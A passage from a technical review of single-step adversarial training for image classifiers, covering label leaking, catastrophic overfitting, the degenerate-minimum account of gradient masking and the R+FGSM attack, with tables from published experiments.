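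The reversing classifier fits both observations. With two classes, Step-LL is the same attack as FGSM with the predicted label, because moving towards the less likely class means moving away from the predicted one. The classifier therefore keeps its clean accuracy of 77% on Step-LL images, and training on those images would reward the reversal. Its accuracy would exceed 77% only if the attack used the true labels.

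The gradient formula suggests that something similar happens with many classes. A Step-LL perturbation raises the least likely class and lowers the classes the network favours, chiefly the predicted one. In training, the predicted class is usually the true class, so a network can reduce its loss by learning to predict whichever class the perturbation lowered. On Step-LL images this only reproduces the network's clean prediction, but on FGSM images it gives the true class, because that is always the class FGSM lowers.

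He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for label leaking directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* by separating the label from the image. They trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 until it lost its robustness to iterative attacks. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. An ordinary network should do so less than 10% of the time, since there are ten classes and the attack pushes away from the chosen one. The rate rose above 90% after training with $\epsilon = 16/255$, but reached only about 40% with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

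At the larger $\epsilon$, the network's prediction therefore depended mostly on the label used to create the perturbation, not on the image. He and colleagues also attacked a single test image using each of the ten labels, with increasing step sizes. Small steps could still fool the network, but near the full step size, the perturbation for a given label made the network more likely to predict that label, whether or not it was correct.

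This largely reconciles the two explanations. A step that should raise the loss for label $c$ lowers it instead, as Na and colleagues proposed, whichever label is used in the formula. Accuracy rises above the clean level only if that label adds information the network couldn't get from the image, as the true label does on every image the network would otherwise misclassify.

### Testing and training without the true label

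For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend FGSM with the predicted label. They also suggest an attack that makes the model's predicted probabilities on the perturbed image differ as much as possible from those on the clean one. Neither attack uses the true label, so the perturbation adds no information about it beyond what the clean image and the network already supply. This prevents label leaking, but the test can still be weak. The reversing classifier would score 77% against FGSM with the predicted label, the same as its clean accuracy, although a step of 0.04 defeats it on every image.

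Their comparison of one-step attacks for training also covered FGSM with the predicted label and a step that makes the prediction less certain. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent after 90,000 training steps, with FGSM as the test attack throughout.

| Training perturbation | Clean | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
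| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Step that maximises the entropy of the prediction | 76.4 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Step-LL | 76.3 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Random sign for each pixel | 76.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 32.7 |

True-label FGSM, whose row label leaking inflates, also has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

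Training on predicted labels gained only 3.3 points at $\epsilon = 16$, which is hard to explain. FGSM with the predicted label produces the same image as ordinary FGSM whenever the model is right, which is about three times in four at the end of training. Training on those images should therefore help against FGSM on most photographs. The reversing classifier doesn't explain the result, since training on predicted labels would reward its reversal as much as training with Step-LL does. Kurakin and colleagues give no reason for the small gain.

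They also trained models on two variants that use the size of the gradient as well as its sign, and tested the models with Step-LL. At $\epsilon = 16$ the models scored 22.5% and 25.0%. The variant that gave 22.5% scales the whole perturbation to a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$. Inception v3 usually takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or about 268,000 values. A length of 16 spread over that many values changes each by about 0.03 on the 0–255 scale, so training on such images is close to training on clean ones.

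*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* suggests that least-likely targets would not prevent leaking, because images of the same class might tend to have the same least likely class, which would still reveal the true label. A random target has no such connection to the image, yet training with Step-LL and training with random targets gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other at every $\epsilon$. If the connection exists, it made no visible difference here.

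Models that train on Step-LL images can still leak labels when the test attack is FGSM. In the ImageNet table, FGSM accuracy after Step-LL training rises from 72.9% at $\epsilon = 2$ to 76.2% at $\epsilon = 8$, and Kurakin and colleagues attribute such rises to label leaking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports a much larger effect on CIFAR-10. It compares three one-step training attacks with $\epsilon = 8$ on a wide 28-layer ResNet: FGSM, an attack that targets the least likely class, and one that targets the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability.

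| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | 7-step attack | FGSM from an undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Least likely class | 92.6 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 80.9 |
| Most confusing class | 86.4 | 70.7 | 37.6 | 84.3 |

The FGSM row shows the clearest label leaking in these experiments. The network correctly classified 99.1% of images perturbed by FGSM with its own gradient, but barely more than half of the clean ones. Wang and Zhang trained only on perturbed images, so the network never had to classify clean ones during training. FGSM perturbations from an undefended model left accuracy at about the clean level, which suggests that the network could recover the label only from patterns produced with its own gradient.

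Training on the least likely class protected clean accuracy but not robustness. FGSM accuracy was still 5.3 points above clean accuracy, and seven steps reduced accuracy to zero. Only the most confusing class gave a network with no excess and some resistance to the iterative attack. (Starting from a random point helped all three, and raised the figure for FGSM training under seven steps from 0.0% to 46.4%.)

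Wang and Zhang attribute the difference to the strength of the attacks. A small perturbation can seldom turn an image into something as different as its least likely class, but the most confusing class is usually close. On one network they trained using FGSM with a random start, a single step towards the most confusing class left accuracy at 55.4%, about the same as FGSM at 55.8%. A single step towards the least likely class left it at 75.5%.

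Targeting the most confusing class still uses the true label, because finding the most probable wrong class requires knowing which class is right. With only two classes, the attack is exactly FGSM, and the reversing classifier would get every image right. The success of training with this attack on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot come simply from withholding the true label. With $\epsilon$ of 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang again ran into label leaking and gradient masking. On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 16$, one-step training suffered severely from both, and they switched to two steps of size 8.

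### Label information and the collapse of one-step training

Later work connects label leaking to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network in single-step adversarial training suddenly loses its robustness to iterative attacks while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or even rises. He et al. attribute this to "self-fitting", in which the network learns to recognise information that its own gradient has put into the perturbation and stops relying on the image. In their runs, robustness collapsed at epoch 23 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and at epoch 10 with $\epsilon = 16/255$.

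They traced much of this effect to one of the 64 channels in the network's first layer, the one whose output varied most across the training images. After the collapse at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the ResNet-18 classified 99.3% of FGSM images correctly. When they removed the channel, FGSM accuracy dropped to 13.0%, while clean accuracy, at about 76%, changed by only 0.4 points. The same operation lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points in a network that had not collapsed. When they continued training without the channel, robustness to iterative attacks returned for some epochs before the network collapsed again.

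This is good evidence that a collapsed network handles perturbations and pictures separately. The separation was less clean in a larger network, a wide 28-layer ResNet, where removing a channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and clean accuracy by 10.4 points. He and colleagues also showed that taking several steps does not always prevent the collapse. Extra iterations didn't help with $\epsilon = 16/255$ and steps of 12/255 or more, which qualifies the 2016 suggestion that iterative perturbations are too varied to leak labels.

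*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (ICCV 2025) also reports that label information can transfer between images. After a collapse, adding a perturbation computed on some images to others makes the network much more likely to predict the intended label. The paper's training method computes an FGSM perturbation for each class on a plain grey image. It then randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for an image's class before computing the image's own perturbation, so the pattern no longer reliably indicates the label. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 16/255$ had 25.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, compared with 0% after plain FGSM training. The method also softens the training labels and penalises differences between clean and perturbed predictions, so this comparison doesn't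 show how much of the gain comes from removing label information.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports a strong link between the collapse, in which the attack loses its effectiveness, and adversarial examples made from clean images that the network already misclassifies. These are the images on which the true label can leak.

Other results suggest that the collapse doesn't require true labels. Wang and Zhang's network, trained on attacks towards the least likely class, had no robustness to a seven-step attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool. In its usual form, DeepFool moves from the predicted class towards the nearest decision boundary and doesn't need the true label. When an attack does use true labels, the collapse is visible as an accuracy above the clean level.

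Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, argues instead that the parameters drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. He trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He argues that after this collapse, the training attack has no effect and the network effectively trains on clean images.

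He and colleagues measured 99.3% accuracy on FGSM images and 76% on clean ones at the same $\epsilon$, whereas an attack with no effect would leave the two equal. Their set-up differed in that they switched off weight decay, a standard regulariser, to make the collapse happen reliably. Perturbation size may also matter, because the random-label test succeeded far less often at 8/255 than at 16/255. Both groups ran their tests on small images, not on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the model that Kurakin and colleagues trained on Step-LL images was no more accurate under its own training attack than on clean images, yet it still failed against iterative attacks, so label leaking by itself cannot explain why one-step training failed.

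## The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the training objective. Adversarial training should minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation. With a one-step attack in place of the inner maximum, it minimises something else:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta,\, x^{adv}_\theta,\, y)\big],$$

where $x^{adv}_\theta$ is the FGSM or Step-LL version of $x$. The attack uses the model's own gradient, so the parameters $\theta$ determine both the perturbation and how the model classifies the result. The loss can therefore fall because the model has learned to classify harmful perturbations correctly, or because its gradient has changed and the attack now returns harmless ones.

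Tramèr and colleagues describe two kinds of model that minimise this loss. For a robust model,

$$J(\theta, x^{adv}_\theta, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0,$$

so the attack finds roughly the worst perturbation, and even that one does little harm. For a degenerate one,

$$J(\theta, x^{adv}_\theta, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

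so the training loss is low only because the linear estimate behind the attack has become a bad one. The first version of their paper puts it more concretely: the model is the same as an undefended one, except that its gradient points in a harmless direction. Such a model also does well on clean images, which make up the rest of the training batch.

### Argued, not proved

They call both solutions global minima and argue, without proving it, that both exist for model families "with high expressive power", meaning networks that can represent very complicated functions.

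Part of a proof is easy, because the usual classification loss is never negative, so a model with a loss near zero on every attacked training image is effectively a global minimiser, whatever its loss elsewhere in the permitted box. A full proof must also show that a network can have a low loss at the points the attack reaches, a gradient that directs the attack to those points, and adversarial examples elsewhere in the box. This seems safe to assume for a large enough network, since there are finitely many training images and each constrains the function at only a few places. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough hidden units can come arbitrarily close to any function, to argue that networks can at least represent robust classifiers. The theorem doesn't quite justify the assumption here, because it concerns a function's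 values and FGSM depends on its slopes.

For a network of fixed size, such as Inception v3, the claim is weaker still. At test time, the 2016 model misclassifies more than a quarter of the Step-LL images generated from it, so it does not appear to be at a global minimum of either kind. The first version of the paper claims only that training converges to a solution *closer* to the degenerate minimum than to the robust one. This is enough to support the argument that a low loss under the training attack does not show which kind of model the training has produced.

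### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image has a single pixel that an attacker may change by up to 1 in either direction. The loss is 0.1 at a change of −1, 0.6 at −0.05, 0.4 at +0.05 and 3 at +1, and it is linear between these points. At the clean image the loss is 0.5 and the slope is $(0.4 - 0.6)/0.1 = -2$.

FGSM uses only that slope. The slope is negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel by the full amount, and the linear estimate of the resulting loss is $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$. The actual loss at −1 is 0.1, lower than on the clean image. The worst permitted change is in the other direction and gives a loss of 3. The approximation ratio, which is the loss from the one-step attack divided by the loss from a strong attack, is $0.1/3$, or about 3%.

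The table compares this classifier with an undefended one and a robust one. The undefended classifier has the same losses at −1, 0 and +1 but no dip in between, so its loss rises all the way from −1 to +1. The robust classifier has a loss of 0.3 everywhere. The last column is the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, which is what Goodfellow and colleagues minimised in training.

| Classifier | Clean loss | Loss after FGSM | Worst permitted loss | Training loss |
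|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| Undefended, with the dip | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Robust | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The robust classifier and the one with the dip have the same training loss, although the worst case is ten times as bad for the one with the dip. Adding the dip also changes the undefended classifier much less than making it robust would. The dip covers a twentieth of the permitted range and moves the loss by about a tenth, which is enough because FGSM uses the sign of the slope and ignores the loss further out.

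This example shows several oddities of single-step-trained models. A change of −0.05 raises the loss to 0.6, so a small step does more harm than the full one, just as Step-LL did more harm to the 2016 model at $\epsilon = 2$ than at $\epsilon = 8$. An attacker who computes FGSM on the undefended classifier gets +1, which is the worst case. The slope at the clean image is steeper than the average slope across the range (2 against 1.45), so the gradient has not vanished, but it points away from the worst case.

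The one-pixel example is misleading in one respect, because taking many small steps from the clean image would fail here too. The steps would oscillate around −0.05, since with one pixel there is no way around the bump. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the iterative attacks of 2016 got past whatever obstacle the training had put near the image.

### How training could get there

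Tramèr and colleagues liken the model's weakening of the attack to reward hacking, where an agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. But gradient descent does not directly push the parameters towards a misleading gradient. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so a parameter update cannot take into account how the perturbation will change in response. Each update treats the current perturbation as fixed and lowers the loss at the perturbed input.

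The degenerate state plausibly persists once training reaches it. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. At a loss of 3, $p$ is 0.05 and the magnitude is 0.95. At a loss of 0.1, $p$ is 0.90 and the magnitude is about 0.1. Attacked images therefore cause large parameter changes while the attack works, but have little further influence once it stops working. Tramèr and colleagues make the second half of this argument in the first version of their paper, where they say that training on this objective cannot escape such a minimum.

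Their MNIST results are consistent with a degenerate minimum. After six epochs of training on FGSM images, one network misclassified 3.6% of FGSM images made with its own gradient and 18.2% of those made with the gradient of another, undefended network. After six more epochs, the first error rate was 3.8% and the second had fallen only to 15.5%.

### Measurements on the ImageNet model

If the 2016 model (usually called v3-adv) is near the degenerate minimum, a one-step attack on it should be much weaker than a strong iterative attack, and the gap should be larger than on an ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues measured this gap in several ways.

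| Measure | Ordinary Inception v3 | v3-adv |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of Step-LL | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the loss gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For the first result, the paper says that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimal loss on the ordinary model and within 7% on v3-adv. The wording is ambiguous, but these percentages must be the share of the optimal loss that the one-step attack reaches. Read literally, they would mean that the attack reached 81% and 93% of the optimum, so adversarial training would have made it more effective. The MNIST results rule this out, because the corresponding figure for two of the trained networks is 0%, which the paper presents as a sign that the linear approximation had got worse.

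Even 19% is low, so an ordinary Inception v3 is already far from linear at $\epsilon = 16$. It doesn't follow that the one-step attack fails on it. The loss has no upper limit, and an iterative attack can go on raising it long after the model has got the image wrong. Suppose a strong attack reaches a loss of 10 on both models. A ratio of 19% means a loss of 1.9, which leaves the correct class a probability of 0.15 and usually means an error. With a ratio of 7% the loss is 0.7, the probability is 0.50 and the model is probably right. (The "optimal" loss is itself only what one iterative attack could find, so the true ratios can be lower but not higher.)

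Cosine similarity is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On a perfectly linear model, the one-step and iterative perturbations would be identical. When both perturbations change every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, a similarity of 0.13 means that their signs agree on 56.5% of the pixel values, and 0.02 means 51%, where chance would give 50%. The gradient of v3-adv at the clean image therefore carries almost no information about where the iterative attack ends up.

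Adversarial training increased the average length of the gradient by 70% on ImageNet and barely changed it on MNIST (from 0.12 to 0.11). It therefore doesn't work like defensive distillation, which shrinks gradients until attacks run into numerical problems. The loss around the images is not flat, and an attacker gains nothing by computing the gradient more precisely.

Later accounts sometimes misdescribe the degenerate minimum. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attribute it to a loss that is flat around the natural images, and they argue that training on multi-step attacks has the same problem. Their gradient measurements come from an MNIST network trained on multi-step attacks, so they don't bear on v3-adv. Their claim about multi-step training is also shaky. They used second-order information to attack a network trained on PGD with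 a per-pixel limit of 0.3. Under the same limit, the network's accuracy was 91.3% against their attack and 92.5% against PGD, so their attack was only slightly stronger than PGD. Accuracy fell to 0.0% only when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal. That is a real weakness, but the training had not covered that kind of perturbation. They saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10.

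### The shape of the loss

The loss-surface plots show what the averages hide. Tramèr and colleagues took an image $x$ and plotted the loss of v3-adv at

$$x + \epsilon_1\, g + \epsilon_2\, g^{\perp},$$

where $g$ is the sign of v3-adv's own gradient and $g^{\perp}$ is a perpendicular direction, taken from an ordinary Inception v4, that leads to an adversarial example. Very close to the image the loss rises sharply along $g$, as the gradient promises. Further out it levels off or falls along $g$, and the high losses lie along $g^{\perp}$.

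The same kind of plot for an MNIST network includes a close-up of the region within 0.03 of the image, a tenth of the permitted change. The close-up's loss scale ends at about 0.0003, while the full plot uses a logarithmic scale that goes up to 1. The bump that decides the direction of the attack is therefore tiny, even compared with the dip in the one-pixel example. The plots cover only MNIST images for which a perturbation from another network fooled the trained one, so they illustrate the effect but cannot show how common it is.

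Another method measures in how many different directions an image is vulnerable. It looks for $k$ perpendicular perturbations that each change every pixel by $\epsilon$ and align with the gradient as closely as possible. If each perturbation has a cosine similarity of at least $\alpha$ with the sign of the gradient, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, because the squared projections of a vector on perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length. So $\alpha$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$.

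For some values of $k$ it is possible to reach this limit exactly. With four pixels and a gradient whose signs are all positive, the patterns

$$(+,+,+,-),\quad (+,+,-,+),\quad (+,-,+,+),\quad (-,+,+,+)$$

are perpendicular to one another, and each has a similarity of $1/2 = 1/\sqrt{4}$ with the gradient's signs. Tramèr and colleagues repeat such patterns across the whole image, using known matrices of order 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. With $k = 100$, each perturbation agrees with the sign of the gradient on 55% of the pixel values, and the linear estimate gives it on average a tenth of the effect of FGSM. They then count how many of the perturbations the model misclassifies.

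On v3-adv, the number of adversarial directions per image had two peaks. For $\epsilon$ of 10 or more, most of the correctly classified images tested had either none or more than 90. The latter are vulnerable in almost any direction slightly aligned with the gradient, which fits poorly with the idea that training left only a few rare weaknesses. A count of zero is harder to interpret because the method starts from a gradient and tries only one family of directions. The image may be robust, or the gradient may have been a poor guide. Either way, the average ratio of 7% may well combine very different images.

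### Why this is more than overfitting

A simpler explanation would be that the model overfitted to its training attack, learning to withstand the perturbations its own gradient produces but staying vulnerable to all others. Such a model would also look strong under its own attack and weak under transferred ones. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing perturbations from the trained model on models that never trained on them.

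The table gives top-1 error rates in percent under Step-LL at $\epsilon = 16$, on 10,000 test images. The figures come from the paper's first version and differ from the final ones by a fraction of a percentage point. For example, the error rate for v3-adv under its own attack is 26.8% in the first version and 26.6% in the final one.

| Perturbations computed on | Error of Inception v3 | Error of v3-adv | Error of Inception v4 |
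|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.7 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| v3-adv | 36.4 | 26.8 | 31.1 |
| Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.5 | 60.2 |

In the middle column, the gap between using v3-adv's own gradient and using an undefended model's is about the same for both undefended models. Inception v3 and v3-adv each misclassify 22.0% of clean images. Step-LL raises v3-adv's error rate by under five percentage points with v3-adv's own gradient, and by about fourteen with the gradient of either undefended model.

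The row for v3-adv is evidence against overfitting. If v3-adv had only learned to resist its own perturbations, they should still fool other models as often as perturbations from other sources do, but they are much less effective. On Inception v4, perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3 cause 39.2% errors and those from v3-adv cause 31.1%. The two source models have the same architecture and differ in whether they had adversarial training. On Inception v3, perturbations from v3-adv cause fewer errors than those from Inception v4, which has a different architecture. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the attack against every model more than it taught v3-adv to resist it.

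Poor transfer alone would not prove this, because iterative perturbations also transfer badly yet are highly effective against the model they come from. The one-step perturbations from v3-adv support the conclusion because they are weak on other models and also reach only 7% of the available loss on v3-adv itself. They still raise Inception v3's error rate 14 points above its clean level, so v3-adv's gradient has lost much, but not all, of its usefulness to an attacker.

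The contrast is sharper on MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM images computed on an undefended network fooled a second network 50.7% of the time. After adversarial training of the first network, its images fooled the second only 25.4% of the time, and many of their perturbations traced the digit and made it fainter. Tramèr and colleagues also ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 1$, which replaces the picture with the signs of the gradient. The trained network still classified 43% of these images correctly, even though they had computed its training perturbations from predicted labels to prevent label leaking.

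Traces of this already appear in the 2014 paper. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 17.9% on its own FGSM images and 19.6% on images from the original network. The original network had an error rate of 40.9% on images from the trained one. They took these results as a sign that the trained network was more robust, which was reasonable because its two error rates differed by only 1.7 points.

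A model can pass the transfer comparison and still mask its gradient. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | FGSM from an undefended VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
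| On FGSM images | 77.1 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 72.5 |
| On PGD images | 68.2 | 40.5 | 33.7 | 66.8 |

The network trained on FGSM images is much more accurate on transferred adversarial images than on those made from its own gradients, as expected without gradient masking. Its accuracy under FGSM also matches that of the PGD-trained network to the decimal, and only the iterative attack shows a difference between them. The transfer comparison can therefore reveal masking but cannot rule it out, especially when the transferred images come from a network of a very different design.

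### MNIST and the input-dropout exception

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the approximation-ratio measurement on five MNIST architectures, before and after training on FGSM images. The last two columns give the trained network's error rate in percent under FGSM computed on the network itself and under the most harmful of five transferred FGSM attacks.

| Architecture | Ratio, undefended | Ratio, trained | Error, own FGSM | Error, worst transferred FGSM |
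|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% | 0% | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3 | 17.9 |
| C, convolutional with tanh activations | 25% | 0% | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| D, fully connected | 49% | 16% | 25.5 | 32.1 |

The ratio fell for every architecture, and to zero for two of them, but the final levels differed considerably. Architecture D kept the highest ratio, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to its being nearly linear. This agrees with their assumption about expressive power, since a model that can represent little nonlinearity cannot make a linear estimate very inaccurate. Yet D also has the highest error rate in the table under transferred attacks, so its near-linearity makes the attack accurate without making the model robust.

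Architecture B is the exception. During training it drops 20% of the input pixels at random, and after training its own gradient gives the stronger attack, as it should. Without the dropout layer, it behaves like the others. Tramèr and colleagues believe that dropping pixels makes the attacked images more diverse. But adding input dropout to A, C and D helped only marginally and slowed training considerably, and earlier work had found that it reduces accuracy on ImageNet, so they left it out of their ImageNet models.

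A later result casts some doubt on the diversity explanation. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) tries a similar method on CIFAR-10, where one-step training tends to collapse, by masking a share of the input pixels during training. Masking 10% or 20% postponed the collapse almost to the end of training, and masking 30% or more prevented it. But training was also stable when each image kept the same mask throughout. A fixed mask adds no variety from one epoch to the next, so masking must help in some other way, at least on CIFAR-10.

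### When masking sets in

The measurements on v3-adv were made after training, so they can't show whether its gradient was misleading from the start or became so along the way. On CIFAR-10, researchers have observed the gradient becoming misleading during training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tracked what they call gradient alignment,

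$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the permitted box. It equals 1 when the gradient has the same direction throughout the box, in which case FGSM is exact. In the one-pixel example the slope at the clean image agrees in sign with the slope elsewhere only over the 5% of the range that the dip covers, so the alignment is $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$.

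For the first 20 or so epochs the one-step attack was excellent. The average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, which corresponds to an approximation ratio of at least 95%. Then, around epoch 23, everything changed within a single epoch:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

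The similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. This single run illustrates the two-minima argument. Training first moves towards a robust model, with an accurate attack and moderate accuracy against it, then switches to a state in which the attack is useless and the training accuracy is twice as high.

Vivek and Babu saw the same development in a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10. After 4,000 training iterations, the losses under FGSM and PGD were close together and the loss surface around the images was smooth. By iteration 60,000, the losses were far apart and the surface had a sharp bend near the image. The change seems to have begun around iteration 8,000, when the network's raw outputs for FGSM images and for iterative ones started to diverge. After training, the network's loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step. In a network trained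 on PGD images, the outputs stayed close throughout and the loss rose steadily.

The sudden version is usually called catastrophic overfitting, a name from *Fast is better than free* (2020). *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* explains it as overfitting to the weaker attack, which fits poorly with the transfer results of Tramèr and colleagues. The term is accurate in that the network keeps improving against the one attack used in training while it gets worse against everything else. But this isn't overfitting in the ordinary sense of doing well on training data and badly on new data, because *Fast is better than free* reports that accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images.

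A model does not have to be very expressive for this to happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse, at $\epsilon = 10/255$, in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Such a network's loss is far from zero, so it cannot be at a global minimum in the sense of the original argument, yet it still finds a degenerate solution. The network is also small enough to examine filter by filter. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind that amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, and the ReLU activation set those values to zero, so the filter contributed little to the gradient. A little random noise made nearly half of the values positive, and the gradient then pointed in a very different direction. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment went back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find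 individual filters that caused the collapse.

They also offer a reason why one-step training works at first. They prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide single-layer network with random initial parameters, and in the ResNet-18 it started at 0.85. The gradient is therefore a good guide before training, and the network learns the degenerate state during training.

Whether v3-adv collapsed suddenly is unknown. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on ImageNet with FGSM at $\epsilon$ of 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually. The 2016 run differed in that it mixed perturbation sizes and included clean images, and the finished model did not score higher under Step-LL than on clean images. The published figures fit a gradual move towards the degenerate minimum at least as well as a sudden one.

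## A random step before the gradient

A gradient that misleads only very close to the image is easy to get around: an attacker can move away from the image first and compute the gradient there. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It changes every pixel by $\alpha$ in a random direction, up or down, and spends the rest of the allowance on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y_{true})\big).$$

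Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is a list of independent normal random numbers, one per pixel. The attack, called R+FGSM, uses only their signs, so the random step moves each pixel up or down with equal probability. R+Step-LL, the version for the least likely class, uses $y_{LL}$ and subtracts the second step instead of adding it. Both attacks need only one gradient, like FGSM.

Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/2$. The random half-step and the gradient half-step then either add up or cancel, so each pixel changes by the full $\epsilon$ or not at all. If the loss were linear, the random half-step would contribute nothing on average, and the attack would have half the effect of FGSM. On the three-pixel cat classifier, it would lower the score by an average of 0.48 instead of 0.96, which is too little to change the prediction from "cat". The random step therefore weakens the attack unless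 the gradient at the clean image is a poor indicator of which changes raise the loss.

The random step helps on the one-pixel classifier with the dip, where FGSM reaches a loss of only 0.1. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the random step moves to +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The slope is positive at both points. From +0.5, the gradient step continues to +1, where the loss is 3, the worst case. From −0.5, it returns to the clean image, where the loss is 0.5. The average loss is 1.75. An iterative attack with two steps of 0.5 computes one more gradient but reaches a loss of only 0.5, because it always follows the misleading slope at the clean image to −0.5 and then steps back.

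### The attack on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues ran the same comparison on 10,000 ImageNet test images with $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 8$. IRv2-adv has a different architecture, Inception ResNet v2, but they trained it the same way as v3-adv, on its own Step-LL images. The figures are top-1 error rates in percent.

| Model | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
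| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| v3-adv | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| IRv2-adv | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

Step-LL raised the error rate of v3-adv, the adversarially trained Inception v3, by fewer than five percentage points over its clean level, while R+Step-LL raised it by almost 43. Adversarial training appears to have cut Inception v3's error rate by 43 points when measured with Step-LL, but the reduction was 15 points when measured with R+Step-LL.

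The jump comes from where R+Step-LL computes the gradient. Its gradient step has size 8 instead of 16, and a linear estimate is usually better over a shorter distance, but the shorter step can't explain the jump. In the 2016 experiment, a Step-LL attack of size 8 from the clean image left the trained model's accuracy at 74.5%, slightly higher than an attack of size 16 did.

R+Step-LL also beat Step-LL on the three undefended models, by 6 to 10 points. Tramèr and colleagues infer that a network's loss is generally less smooth near the images. Adversarial training seems to have worsened this roughness, which ordinary networks already have.

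Two-step Iter-LL differs from R+Step-LL only in its first half-step, which follows the gradient at the clean image instead of random signs. R+Step-LL was the stronger attack on v3-adv, 64.8% to 58.3%, a gap far too large to come from the choice of test images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. The comparison supports this only for the first half-step, since both attacks still need a gradient for the second.

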